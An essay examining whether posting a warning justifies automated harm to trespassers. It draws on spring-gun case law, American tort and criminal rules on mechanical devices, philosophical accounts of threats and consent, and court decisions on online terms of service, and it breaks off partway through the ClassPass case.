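# When a warning justifies automated harm to the person warned

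## What a warning is, and what it is supposed to change

A warning is information that an act will or may lead to harm, given so that the hearer can avoid the harm. People who set up devices that hurt, fine, block or ban others usually post a warning, and they tend to answer complaints from the people affected with "you were warned". English landowners said this about spring guns, the trip-wired firearms they set against poachers, and operators of speed cameras and online platforms say versions of it today. Whether this is a good answer is a question for moral philosophers as well as courts. Farrell writes in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990) that it is "not at all obvious" how telling someone that we will harm her if she does a certain thing bears on whether we may harm her once she has done it.

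### The guarded yard

Suppose an owner paints a line across the entrance to her yard and installs a machine that acts on anyone who crosses it. The machine might lock the inner gate, report the visitor to the police, send a fine, give a painful shock, or shoot. A sign beside the line names the consequence and is equally large and clear in every case. Almost nobody thinks "you were warned" answers a complaint about being shot as well as it answers a complaint about a locked gate. So the warning can't be a complete answer on its own. When it seems sufficient, something else must be helping to justify the harm, perhaps its smallness or the owner's right to keep people out.

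Machines that hurt trespassers without killing them are already on offer. TNW's *Intruders beware* (2024) describes Eve, a camera from the Slovenian startup PaintCam. It recognises faces, plays a recorded order to leave within five seconds, and then fires paintballs or tear gas pellets. TNW's reporter was not sure it was legal. PaintCam had a working demo rather than a finished product when it listed Eve on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. It raised about $86,000 in total from 60 backers, mostly on another platform.

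### Whose danger is it?

A hiker who tells another hiker that the path ends at a cliff is only giving a warning, since the cliff would be there even if she said nothing. The yard owner also warns people of a danger, but she created that danger so that she could warn them about it.

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, distinguishes a warning from a threat with a three-person case. N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing. L, who had no part in the plan, finds out and warns M. L may have put a good deal of pressure on M's choices, but he has not wronged M and has probably done him a favour, because he only reports a situation that exists anyway. If N tells M the same thing himself, he is making a threat, which is a statement that the speaker will bring about a harm unless the hearer complies.

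The yard sign fits both definitions. It gives visitors information they can use to stay safe, and it also announces what the owner herself will bring about. Owners naturally prefer to call it a warning, which puts them in L's position. Farrell, writing about people who announce their own future violence, says he would rather call such announcements threats.

The choice of word matters because a threat does more than inform the hearer. In Anderson's example, L falsely tells M that N is out to get him. L has deceived M, but it is unclear that he has committed any crime against him. If L instead falsely says that he himself is about to attack M, that may well be assault, even though L never meant to attack. Both statements are false, so a difference in information cannot explain this. Anderson argues that a threatener uses his power over the other person and so narrows what that person can do.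 On this account, an owner who posts the sign with no machine behind it may be doing more than lying, at least if visitors have reason to believe her. Whether they do depends on background facts, such as whether people commonly carry out threats of that kind and whether the hearer could easily avoid this one.

The owner's best argument is that a stranger can easily avoid being harmed by the machine. A robber's victim must give up her own money to stay unhurt, whereas a stranger only has to stay out of a yard she had no right to enter. This argument holds only if the owner has the right to draw the line where she does. If she paints it across a public footpath, walkers have to give up a path they had a right to use, and the owner is acting much more like the robber.

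A robber, an owner and a shopkeeper all make proposals of the same form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on coercion. One party, P, tells another, Q, that P will do a certain thing if Q performs a certain act, and will not do it otherwise.

A travel agent who will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays is making a proposal with the same conditional form as a threat. Threats differ from offers in that refusing a threat would leave Q worse off than some baseline. That baseline could be what Q can predict will happen or what Q is morally entitled to expect from P, and the two can give different answers. Kiener, in *Coercion*, quotes the standard example, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative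 to what the slave can predict, since the beating was going to happen anyway, but it is plainly a threat relative to what the slave is entitled to.

The same pair of baselines makes Farrell's puzzle about the yard more precise. A sign changes what people can predict, and after a week with the shock machine, everyone on the street expects a shock at the line. But the slave also expected his beatings, and that gave his owner no right to beat him. To justify the shock, the sign has to change what a visitor can claim from the yard's owner, and it is not clear how information alone could do that.

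### What "automated" adds

A harm is automated when a device or program imposes it and no person decides on that case at the time. The owner sets a rule in advance, such as "shock whoever crosses", and switches the device on, but nobody looks at the particular visitor and decides whether to shock them.

The same hardware can meet the definition of automated harm in one mode and not in another. *Security Camera Gets Several Defensive Upgrades* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a hobbyist who mounted a toy foam-dart gun on his garage camera. He can aim it from a tablet and choose the target himself, or leave it in autonomous mode, in which no person chooses. Eve combines the two approaches. When a stranger appears beside someone it recognises, it sends the owner a prompt and lets her decide. A paintball is an automated harm if it is fired after the five-second countdown, but not if the owner fires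 it by tapping the screen.

Automation also blurs the line between threat and warning. An owner who has switched the machine on and left for the weekend can talk about it the way the hiker talks about the cliff, as something over there that will hurt you. In a sense she is right, because nothing she now wants or decides will make a difference, but she is responsible for her earlier decision to switch it on. Farrell illustrates this with an imaginary device that retaliates against attackers and that nobody can deactivate for a set period. Someone who makes an ordinary threat may have to justify both issuing it and later carrying it out, while someone who installs the device has to justify only installing it. Notice therefore helps the yard owner only if it helps show that she was allowed to set the machine up in the first place.

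Real machines seldom leave their owners so powerless to stop them. The garage gun, for example, has a spoken password that turns it off. An owner who could have stopped a machine and did not has made a further choice that needs defending.

The more an automated device's response depends on how software classifies a visitor, the less she can learn from an accurate sign about what will happen to her. A tripwire or pressure plate is a simple trigger that treats a burglar, a child chasing a ball and a paramedic alike. That is a terrible feature, but it means the owner can state on a sign, with complete accuracy, that anything stepping there will set it off. A system like Eve sorts people. Its owner marks faces as friend or foe in an app, and software matches whoever appears against that list. This allows it to spare the regular postman, which no tripwire can do, but a visitor can no longer work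 out from the sign how it will treat her. She may read that the machine acts on unauthorised persons and correctly believe that the owner's son invited her, yet she can't check whether anyone added her to the list. Even if someone did, the camera may fail to match her face in the dark.

### Notice before the act and notice before the penalty

The sign at the line gives conduct notice, which comes before a person acts and states which act will bring which consequence, so that the person can avoid the penalty. Procedural notice comes after the act but before the penalty takes effect, so that the person can respond, for example by pointing out that the camera misread a number plate or that he had permission. If the owner's machine fines people, the sign is conduct notice, and a letter saying that she will collect the money in fourteen days unless the visitor objects is procedural notice. For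 a person who did nothing wrong, procedural notice is often the only useful kind.

Eve's countdown is conduct notice about a new act, that of staying. It comes after the crossing and before the paintball, as procedural notice would, but it gives the visitor only five seconds to leave and no way to explain that he is the plumber. Of the five machines, the ones that fine and report leave time for an answer before anything serious happens. A machine that shocks or shoots on contact gives no chance to answer, so any justification for the harm has to rest on the sign.

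### Four things the reply can mean

A man reads the warning sign, climbs in anyway to fetch his drone, and gets a shock. When the owner tells him "You were warned," she could mean any of four things.

She could mean that he agreed to it. That depends on whether he understood what was at stake and did something that amounted to accepting the shock from her. Knowing about a risk is not nearly enough. He may have hoped that the machine was broken or thought he could outrun it, and people who gamble on escaping a harm have not usually given anyone permission to inflict it.

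She could mean that he could have avoided the shock, which is a claim about his options. The test is whether he had a real and reasonable way to avoid it by choosing differently. He did, since he could have rung the bell and asked for his drone. If a dog had been chasing him, he could have read the sign just as easily, but his alternatives would have been much worse. This test doesn't depend on consent, so he can have had every chance to stay out even if he never agreed to the shock.

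Or she could mean that he lost his right not to be shocked. Philosophers call this forfeiture, and the usual ground for it is what the person did to others. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man who is culpably trying to kill someone out of jealousy has no right, in those circumstances, against the lethal force that would stop him. His victim need not have warned him. Going the other way, a meter reader with a legal right of entry does nothing wrong by crossing the line, and no size of lettering can cost her a right. Notice could still matter at the margin, because several theorists hold that a person forfeits only if he was responsible for the threat he posed, and one version of that view requires him to have been aware that what he was doing was dangerous. But the awareness in question concerns danger to other people. The yard sign informs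 the man of a danger to himself. (The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses "forfeiture" for something else, the idea that whoever knowingly passes up a safe alternative cannot complain, and that idea belongs with avoidability.)

Finally, she could mean that she took proper care. The test is then whether her sign was big enough, lit at night and in a language her neighbours read. She can pass even if the visitor never saw the sign because a thief had taken it down an hour earlier. This kind of care makes sense for a quarry owner who posts blasting times, since the blasting has a purpose that hurting walkers does not serve. It makes less sense for a shock machine, which protects the yard by hurting people or by the prospect of hurting them, and an owner can take great care over the sign and still be wrong to use the machine.

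These claims are easy to confuse because the same sign is evidence for all of them. Kiener describes a similar confusion about the word "coercion". If someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a man, the threat may well wrongfully interfere with you, but it would not excuse the killing. A threat to break the same window might also be too slight to void your consent to a contract. Likewise, a warning can meet the test for one claim and fail the tests for others.

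### What the owner would gain

Even when a reading holds up, it may not show what the owner would most like to show, which is that the shock was justified, meaning that it was permissible to inflict it. The self-defence literature has two main ways to justify a harm. The first is liability. If the visitor was liable to the shock, it does not wrong him, so he cannot complain or claim compensation, and he may not fight back. The second is a lesser-evil justification. In the stock example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills one. The man who dies kept his right not to be killed, and the bystander could override it only because the good at stake was so much larger than the harm. Many people think someone owes compensation afterwards. Saving a lawnmower is unlikely to be a large enough good to justify a shock in this way.

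An excuse is weaker than a justification because it concedes that the act was wrong and denies only that the agent deserves blame. In the Stanford entry on self-defence, a homeowner who has heard that a murderer is on the loose levels a shotgun at the killer's innocent twin when he comes to the door. Her mistake is reasonable, so she is not culpable, but the twin has done nothing to lose his rights. A yard owner could be in the same position if an electrician had assured her that a lamp lit the warning sign all night and the lamp had failed. We would have reason to think better of her, but the man harmed in her yard would still have a complaint against her.

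A warning can also reduce the damages an owner owes. Courts in many countries cut an injured person's damages when his own carelessness contributed to the injury, and a visitor who read the sign and climbed in anyway is an obvious candidate. But a reduction of, say, a third does not show that the owner was entitled to hurt him. If anything, her liability for the other two thirds suggests that she was not.

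Two questions about the visitor are also easy to confuse: whether he deserves blame, and whether he has a valid complaint against anyone else about how things turned out. Someone who has no such complaint is substantively responsible for the outcome, even if he is not at fault. Suppose a woman buys a cheap train ticket that the railway clearly sells as non-refundable, then misses the train because her sister goes into labour and she stays to help. Nobody would blame her, but she has no claim on the railway for the fare. A burglar who reads the sign and goes in to steal deserves plenty of blame, but if the machine shoots him in the spine, he may still have a very good complaint against the owner.

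## Spring guns: how the law treated the posted trap

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), the Court of King's Bench had to decide whether a landowner could defeat a claim for a gunshot wound by showing that the injured man had been warned. The plaintiff had gone into the defendant's wood to gather nuts. Nine or ten spring guns lay hidden there, and he knew it. He trod on a wire, a gun fired, and he sued. The judges unanimously found for the landowner.

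Landowners had long used spring guns, but the English courts had never settled whether this was lawful. Three years earlier, the judges of the Court of Common Pleas had split evenly in a case about a dog killed by a spear that a landowner had fixed to a tree to protect his game.

### A man who knew about the guns

The judges in *Ilott* conceded that an owner standing in the wood could not have used a dangerous weapon on someone picking nuts, and could not have gained a right to shoot by announcing that he would. They therefore had to explain why a hidden gun was different.

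Justice Best reasoned that an owner may use whatever force he absolutely needs to keep people out, and that an owner who is away needs harsher means than one who is there. He also worried that if gentlemen could not protect their game, they would not live on their estates, and their poor neighbours would lose the gentlemen's "protection and kind offices". Justice Holroyd relied on the warning. He held that since the plaintiff had express notice of the guns, firing the gun was "his act, and not the act of the person who placed the gun".

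Judge Sherman rejected this reasoning in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), decided by the Supreme Court of Connecticut. The defendant had warned his neighbour and then scattered poisoned meal in his own garden to kill the neighbour's trespassing fowls. The court accepted that he had given sufficient notice but still held that the poisoning was not justified.

Sherman began with what each man intended. The nut gatherer meant to commit a small trespass and to avoid the guns if he could, while the owner meant a bullet to hit whoever trod on the wire. Sherman then imagined a neighbour who knows about the gun and walks along his right of way across the field. English lawyers agreed that the owner would be liable if the gun shot him. But this neighbour treads on the wire as voluntarily as the nut gatherer did, so if treading on it makes the shot the nut gatherer's own act, it makes the shot the neighbour's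 own act too. The only remaining difference is that the nut gatherer was trespassing. The court then has to ask whether a trespass warrants a gunshot, and the English judges had already admitted that it does not when the owner fires the gun himself.

Holroyd had also pointed out that the owner was away and could not have prevented the injury. Sherman thought it strange to count this in the owner's favour. By that reasoning, an owner would be liable if he stood by while a trespasser trod on the wire, but not if he set the same gun for the same purpose and went home. He could then improve his legal position by giving up the power to prevent the harm.

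Sherman also rejected the argument that the trespasser could have stayed out. Anyone can avoid punishment by obeying a law he knows, so the same reasoning would justify death for every offence. He thought such a criminal code would in some ways be more tolerable than spring guns, because it would at least give the accused a jury. A spring gun shoots "the malignant poacher and the poor insane wanderer" alike.

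Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, compare a trespasser who defies an owner pointing a gun at him, hoping the owner will relent at the last moment, with one who walks among spring guns, hoping to miss the wires. They see no appreciable difference between the chances the two men take, so it is hard to see why the second should have the weaker claim. Bailey (2012), in *Occupiers' Liability*, classes *Ilott* as a case in which the plaintiff had voluntarily accepted the risk, but a man who hopes to miss the wires has hardly agreed to be shot.

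### A garden with no notice

Holbrook, the defendant in *Bird v Holbrook*, grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he installed a spring gun and ran its wires across the paths about fifteen inches above the ground. He posted no notice and, according to Bailey, asked someone not to mention the gun, "lest the villains should not be detected". A youth named Bird, aged seventeen or nineteen depending on the account, climbed in to fetch a stray peahen, and the gun badly wounded his leg.

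The Court of Common Pleas found for Bird on 9 May 1828. Some sources, including *Bird v. Holbrook* on Quimbee, a study aid for law students, date the case to 1825, which is more likely the year of the shooting.

Best, by now Chief Justice, could side with Bird without abandoning *Ilott*. A gun that nobody knows about can't keep anybody out, so he took the missing notice as a sign that Holbrook had set the gun to injure people rather than to deter them. On this view, a notice is evidence of the owner's purpose, though imperfect evidence. An owner who posts a sign probably wants people to stay away, but if he also loads the gun with live shot, he must be prepared for it to hit someone who ignores the sign or never reads it.

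Justice Burrough went further, arguing that Holbrook could not even have taken Bird into custody if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". This principle doesn't depend on notice. If it is right, a sign would not have helped Holbrook, and the court in *Ilott* was wrong, since it had admitted that the owner could not have shot the nut gatherer in person. Best and Burrough agreed that Holbrook was liable, but their reasons lead to opposite results for a gun with a sign beside it.

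### The Acts of 1827 and 1861

Parliament had already outlawed most spring guns by the time Bird won. *Ilott* caused strong protest, and an Act of 1827 made it a crime to set spring guns, man-traps or similar engines with intent to kill or seriously injure people who came into contact with them. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Cockburn* (2008) that hunger after the Napoleonic Wars had made trespassing in search of food common, and that landowners had set traps in response.

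Parliament re-enacted the ban as section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which also applied in Ireland. The section, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, is broad. It protects a "trespasser or other person", and it treats someone who takes over land and knowingly leaves another person's spring gun in place as if he had set it himself. It still allows people to set the usual traps for vermin, and to keep a spring gun or other such engine inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect it.

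A sign does not make a spring gun in a wood lawful, and a householder who sets one indoors at night does not need a sign. Bohlen and Burns say the English Act allows guns in houses only with adequate notice, but section 31 contains no such condition.

Prosecutors rarely use section 31 now, but they did against Nigel Cockburn. He had welded about twenty four-inch nails to heavy steel plates and hung the device from the roof of a shed, with a wire to the door, so that it would swing down at anyone who came in. In July 2006 an army officer on a lawful search pushed the door open with his arm across his face, and a nail punctured his forearm. Cockburn's lawyer argued that the device ran on gravity and so was not an "engine". The Court of Appeal rejected this, adding that a deep hole with potentially lethal spikes at the bottom would count as a man-trap. The jury had acquitted Cockburn of wounding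 with intent to do grievous bodily harm, but under section 31 it was enough that he had recognised the risk of death or serious injury.

The court could not so easily avoid the 1964 decision in *R v Munks*. Munks had wired a French window to the electricity supply to keep his wife out of the house. The judges in that case held that an "engine" had to be a mechanical contrivance, which his two wires were not. So a yard owner who electrifies her gate might not be guilty under section 31, though she might still be guilty of another offence.

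### The Brineys' farmhouse

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that nobody lived in, and for ten years people broke its windows and took things from it. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted "no trespass" signs, the nearest 35 feet away. In June 1967 they fastened a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, but lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun, and Edward admitted at trial that he had wanted it to be a surprise.

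Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station, had already taken old bottles and fruit jars from the house. In July he came back for more and opened the bedroom door. The shot blew away much of his lower leg, including part of the shinbone. The injury kept him in hospital for 40 days and permanently shortened the leg. He pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

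The trial judge had told the jurors that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against a lawbreaker. A spring gun was justified only against someone who was committing a violent felony or one punishable by death, or who was endangering human life, so breaking into an empty house did not qualify. The Supreme Court of Iowa approved these instructions and upheld the verdict. It declined to decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers had not objected to them at trial.

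Katko knew from the "no trespass" signs that he had no right to be in the house. Someone reading them might expect an arrest or a lawsuit, but would have no reason to expect a shotgun. The Brineys therefore could not claim to have warned him of the harm he suffered, and the court did not strictly have to decide whether a sign about the gun would have protected them from liability. It did, however, quote with approval a passage stating that such a sign would not, from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow.

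Justice Larson dissented. He thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or, as they claimed, only to frighten him. He also noted some authority for excusing an owner whose intruder had ignored an adequate warning. Neither point would have helped the Brineys much, because Edward gave no explanation for using a loaded shell and nobody had warned Katko.

### Notice in the American rules

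The *Restatement* deals separately with devices that threaten death or serious injury and devices that do not. For the milder devices, section 84 protects an owner from liability to a deliberate intruder if the device is reasonably necessary and reasonable in the circumstances. The owner must also have taken reasonable care to tell probable intruders about the device, unless people customarily use that kind of device for the purpose.

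Bohlen and Burns had set out much the same scheme in 1926, when Bohlen was already leading the drafting of the *Restatement*. They started from the rule that an owner who is present must normally tell an intruder to leave before she uses force. A fence or a machine can't do that, but advance notice can take the place of her order. So can custom, because someone who climbs a wall at night in a district full of spiked railings knows there may be spikes even if he can't see them. Notice can also help the device deter intruders, and an owner who deliberately omits it gives people reason to think she wanted to hurt someone.

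Section 85 covers deadly devices. An owner escapes liability only if the intruder was in fact someone she could lawfully have killed or seriously injured in person, such as a burglar who threatened the lives of the people in the house. The comment that the Iowa court quoted adds that giving notice of such a device does not give an owner the privilege to install it to keep out people who threaten nobody's life or limb. This follows from the role of notice with mild devices, where it stands in for the order to leave that an owner must give before using force she is already entitled to use. That order never entitled her to shoot a man for picking nuts, so a sign can't either.

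The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, has a similar rule in section 3.06(5). An owner can claim defence of property for a device only if she meets three conditions. The device must not be designed to kill or seriously injure people, and she must not know that it creates a substantial risk of doing so. Using it must be reasonable in the circumstances as she believes them to be. And either the device must be customary for the purpose, or she must take reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it. A sign satisfies only the last condition. The Code is stricter than the *Restatement* in one respect, since its rule on devices makes no exception for a deadly machine that happens to hit a dangerous burglar.

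Under either text, the sign becomes relevant only after the owner of the guarded yard has worked out how much harm her machine may do. A locked gate needs no sign because it is customary. A machine that gives a painful but harmless shock is unusual, so it needs a sign, and the owner must still show that the shock was a reasonable way to protect the yard. A camera that fires paintballs is harder to classify, because a paintball in the eye can blind someone.

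### Doing it indirectly

Under Burrough's principle, the test is whether the owner could lawfully have done the same thing to the same person with her own hands. Spring guns usually fail this test. Getzler (2006) writes in *Use of Force in Protecting Property* that someone who shoots a night-time burglar dead without believing himself in danger may be guilty of murder in common-law countries, or at least of a lesser homicide. A gun in a wood, a tulip bed or an empty farmhouse therefore fails, but one in a house where a family is asleep is more likely to pass, which may explain why Parliament made an exception for such guns at night.

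American judges have applied the principle even where the owner gave notice. In the Connecticut case *State v. Moore* (1863), a shopkeeper had told the public about the spring guns in his shop and wanted only to stop burglars. The court reasoned that because he could not lawfully have shot a thief there himself, he could not do it indirectly.

Taken literally, however, the principle would prohibit too much. A landowner may not jab a harmless walker with a spike, but she may put up a barbed wire fence that does the same thing. In *Quigley v. Clough* (1899) the Massachusetts court held that a landowner was not liable to a trespasser who hurt himself on barbed wire while crossing the land. Justice Holmes remarked that the wire showed only an intent to make the boundary harder to cross. A Pennsylvania court had likewise found no liability in 1890, when a pedestrian slipped on an icy pavement,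 put out his hand and impaled it on a railing. It thought the points "useful in preventing mischievous boys from climbing over".

For this reason Bohlen and Burns doubt that the common law contains any such general principle. In their view, courts tolerate spikes and wire because the injury is slight, only a little worse than what the owner could inflict in person, and because the owner often has no other practical way to protect the land. Neither reason justifies a spring gun, which does far more harm than the owner could lawfully do herself.

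In *Cockburn*, the Court of Appeal drew a related contrast between defensive measures, such as broken glass or spiked fences, and aggressive devices meant to kill or cause really serious harm. The way an injury happens also matters. A person who climbs a spiked railing in daylight can see the spikes, and if he touches one he can stop with a scratch. A spring gun does all of its damage at once, so the intruder has no chance to stop before he is badly hurt.

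This contrast is not perfect. As Bohlen and Burns point out, a climber may not notice the glass on a high wall until his hand is on it, and nobody sees barbed wire at night. A hedge can hide spikes even in daylight. In such cases the owner has to rely on custom or on the injury being minor.

The rule that an owner may not do through a machine what she could not do in person doesn't imply that she may use a machine wherever she could lawfully act herself. Someone who shoots an intruder because she reasonably but wrongly takes him for a violent burglar usually has a defence. In *State v. Green* (1921) the Supreme Court of South Carolina refused to extend that defence to a man whose spring gun had killed an intruder in an unoccupied house. A defendant who is present must actually believe that she is in danger, and this requirement protects harmless people because she may notice that the intruder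 is a lost child or a drunk neighbour. A spring gun can't form that belief, so an owner who leaves one behind takes the risk that the wrong person will open the door.

### Posner's tulips and the innocent entrant

The Iowa jury's verdict caused a public outcry, and a bill to authorise deadly force in defence of property narrowly failed in the state legislature. While the Brineys' appeal was pending, Posner (1971), in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest*, analysed such cases as an economist. He started from the premise that growing tulips and keeping peafowl are both useful, not from the question of whether life ranks above property. He wanted a rule that would let people do both at the lowest total cost.

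A flat ban on spring guns can make it harder for owners to protect their property. Holbrook lived nearly a mile from his garden, his wall had not kept thieves out, and in the 1820s he could expect little help from the police. A gun may well have been the cheapest protection he could get. Without one, he would have had to pay a watchman, sleep in the summer house or grow something less valuable. But complete freedom to set guns is also harmful, because spring guns maim people and make owners of straying animals afraid to go after them. Posner therefore preferred a standard of reasonableness to a fixed rule. Courts would weigh factors such as the value of the property, the other ways of protecting it, the deadliness of the device and the kind of warning the owner gave.

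On this approach, a warning has some value because it costs very little, deters thieves before anyone gets hurt, and lets the owner of a stray bird know not to climb the wall. It also gives the owner of the tulips a reason to prefer a posted gun to a secret one.

The jury in *Katko* valued the injuries at $20,000, and Katko had pleaded guilty to stealing less than $20 worth of property. Comparing only those figures is a little unfair to Posner's method, which also counts every break-in the gun prevents, and the Brineys had suffered ten years of break-ins. But a gun that nobody knows about prevents very few break-ins.

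The economic case for spring guns is weakest when the entrant is innocent. Philosophers who imagine automatic retaliation machines usually stipulate that only wrongdoers set them off, but real spring guns fired at anyone who triggered them. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (1923), a policeman in Virginia tried the door of a shop, and the owner's spring gun killed him. The North Herts Museum's *Man Traps and Spring Guns at Burymead* records that landowners and their own staff were sometimes the victims. An owner deciding whether to set a gun knows what his tulips are worth but can only guess who will come over the wall, and a stranger bears most of the harm if he guesses wrong.

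Making owners pay for such mistakes, as the court did in *Green*, gives them a reason to guess more carefully. A sign does much less to prevent the mistakes, because a small child can't read it, most adults can't read it in the dark, and a policeman or firefighter may have a duty to go in despite the sign.

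## Did the warned person consent? Posted risks and terms of service

A sign did not let the owner of a spring gun do more harm than the law otherwise allowed. Consent might have. A surgeon may cut a patient open and a boxer may break his opponent's nose, and in each case it matters that the other person agreed. If the man who climbed into the yard for his drone agreed to the shock, the owner no longer has to show that a shock was a reasonable way to guard a lawnmower. Her argument would run like this:

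1. He knew that crossing the line would set off the machine.
2. He crossed it anyway, and nobody forced him to.
3. Anyone who goes ahead with an act, knowing what will follow, agrees to what follows.
4. Nobody wrongs a person by doing to him what he has agreed to.

If all four are true, the shock did not wrong him. Several of them can be disputed in marginal cases. He may have misread the sign, for instance, and most legal systems do not let a person consent to his own killing. But even if he is a sober adult who read every word, and the shock is painful but harmless, the argument still wrongly infers that he agreed to the shock because he knew about it.

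### The dangerous street

A person can knowingly take a risk without consenting to the harm. Suppose a nurse walks home at two in the morning along a street where she knows people are mugged most weeks, though she could have paid for a taxi. If a man takes her phone, he can't claim that she agreed to it, even if he had posted a notice on the corner saying that he robs people there after midnight.

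The yard owner can correctly reply that the nurse had a right to use the street, whereas the man had no right to be in the yard. That difference may matter a great deal, but it has nothing to do with consent. A burglar doesn't reach an agreement with a householder by breaking her window. If trespassing takes away the man's right to complain, it does so because he did wrong. This is the forfeiture claim, which the owner has to defend separately.

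Nineteenth-century English judges also distinguished knowing about a risk from consenting to it, when employers were pleading the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, "no wrong is done to the willing". In *Thomas v Quartermaine* (1887), Lord Justice Bowen pointed out that the maxim refers to the willing, not the knowing. The House of Lords applied the distinction in *Smith v Baker* (1891), where a man drilled rock in a railway cutting while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger and kept working until a stone fell on him. The Lords held that his knowledge did not by itself show that he had accepted the risk, and he kept his damages.

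Some people do agree to automated shocks. Organisers of obstacle races have hung live wires across the course, and runners pay to go through them. A runner and the man in the yard may be equally well informed and get the same jolt from the same kind of device. But the runner has asked the organisers for a race with wires in it, and they know it, whereas the man in the yard has asked the owner for nothing and would rather she didn't know he was there.

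The runner can also change her mind. If she freezes halfway and shouts, a marshal can cut the power, and if he refuses, he can no longer rely on the form she signed. An unattended machine has no one to shut it off, so even a visitor who had truly agreed at the line could not withdraw his consent a second later.

### Signs that make an offer

A posted sign and a person's act can sometimes form a contract without a signature. Barry Beavis parked in a retail park in Chelmsford, where notices allowed two free hours and set an £85 charge for staying longer. He overstayed by almost an hour. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that he had accepted the terms by parking and owed the money.

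This is the best precedent for a yard owner who wants to argue from consent, but her sign lacks something the car park notice had. The notice offered drivers permission to park, and Beavis accepted it. A sign that says "Keep out, or the machine will shock you" offers no permission, so a visitor who goes in accepts nothing. She could rewrite it to say that visitors are welcome on condition that they put up with shocks. But then the people who walked in would not be trespassers, and she would lose what seemed to be the strongest part of her case.

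### What an act of will would have to be

Philosophers disagree about whether Beavis consented by parking, or whether anyone consents by clicking "Agree". *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013) starts with a man on a deadline who clicks through pages of small print to get rid of a software update, then wonders whether he has signed over half his income for life to Bill Gates.

On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, the warned person has not consented. This view holds that every person has a moral power to make an outcome legitimate by consenting to it or by voluntarily giving up a right, and that no further moral principle explains this power. It works only when the choice really expresses the person's will, so it fails if the person is coerced or doesn't know what they are agreeing to.

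On this view, the yard owner has to show that the visitor meant to give up his right against her. A sign is poor evidence of that, because it shows only what he knew.

Scanlon thinks the view is mistaken. In his main example, his gym warns him that it is closing and will give anything left in the lockers to charity after 1 April. He decides to collect his shoes and tennis racquet the following week, then forgets. The owners may dispose of his things, and the warning is a crucial part of what justifies them. But it did not work through an act of his will, since he never decided to part with his racquet and, if anything, decided to keep it.

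A defender of the will-based view could answer that the gym example is not a case of consent. The owners had let members keep things on their premises, and they ended that arrangement with fair notice, which they may do whether or not anyone agrees. If so, the example shows that a person can lack a complaint without having consented, which is compatible with the will-based view of consent.

Scanlon's other case is harder to deal with in this way. A man at a climbing gym signs a waiver giving up any claim for injuries not due to the gym's negligence. The manager tries to draw his attention to what the form means, but he is busy trying to impress the woman beside him and takes none of it in. Scanlon holds that the waiver can still be morally valid, because the man should reasonably have understood what he was doing. Signing a waiver is about as clear a case of consent as there is, so the will-based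 theorist can't say that the case isn't about consent. She has to say that the man keeps his claim, and that the gym is answerable for such injuries even though he didn't listen to the manager.

Scanlon accepts that for some choices, such as marrying or giving away half of one's income, only a deliberate and informed "yes" seems good enough. He argues that when the stakes are very high, nothing less would protect a person well enough against a result he does not want. On this view, the demand for a real act of will comes from the need for protection, and its strength varies with what the person stands to lose. His positive theory of why having a choice matters falls under the question of avoidability.

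Neither side of this dispute supports the yard owner's claim that the intruder consented. If consent is an act of will, she can't show that one took place. If it is enough that a person should have understood what he was doing, the distracted climber should have understood that signing a waiver gives up a claim, because that is what waivers are for. A man going over a fence should understand that he may get a shock, but it is much less clear why he should think that climbing the fence gives the owner permission to shock him.

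### How American courts find assent

Courts have decided a similar question about websites, usually when a company tries to send a customer's complaint to private arbitration by citing a clause in terms the customer never opened. In the early landmark case, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users had clicked a button to download free software, and the page mentioned licence terms only below the part they could see without scrolling. The federal appeals court in New York held that they had not agreed to the terms.

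In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sorted online agreements by how they claim to bind people. A browsewrap treats using the site as acceptance of its terms, and courts consistently refuse to enforce it. A clickwrap shows the terms in a pop-up and requires the user to click or tick a box to accept them, and courts routinely uphold it. A scrollwrap requires the user to scroll through the whole text before accepting. A sign-in wrap falls between these types. The site links to its terms with a notice that some action, such as signing up, will count as acceptance, but it doesn't require the user to look at them.

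A sign-in wrap binds the user only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user does something that unambiguously shows her assent. The Ninth Circuit took both requirements from its decision in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), where the notice was in tiny, barely legible grey type. The buttons were labelled "Continue", and the page had no statement that pressing them meant accepting any terms.

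Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, in January 2020. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed when they reopened, and she sued. She had passed through three screens that mentioned the Terms of Use:

- The first told her that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing, but in the smallest type on the page and underneath a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at.
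- The second announced that she would agree "by signing up", although its only button read "Continue".
- The third had the sentence "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button reading "Redeem now", and did not connect the two.

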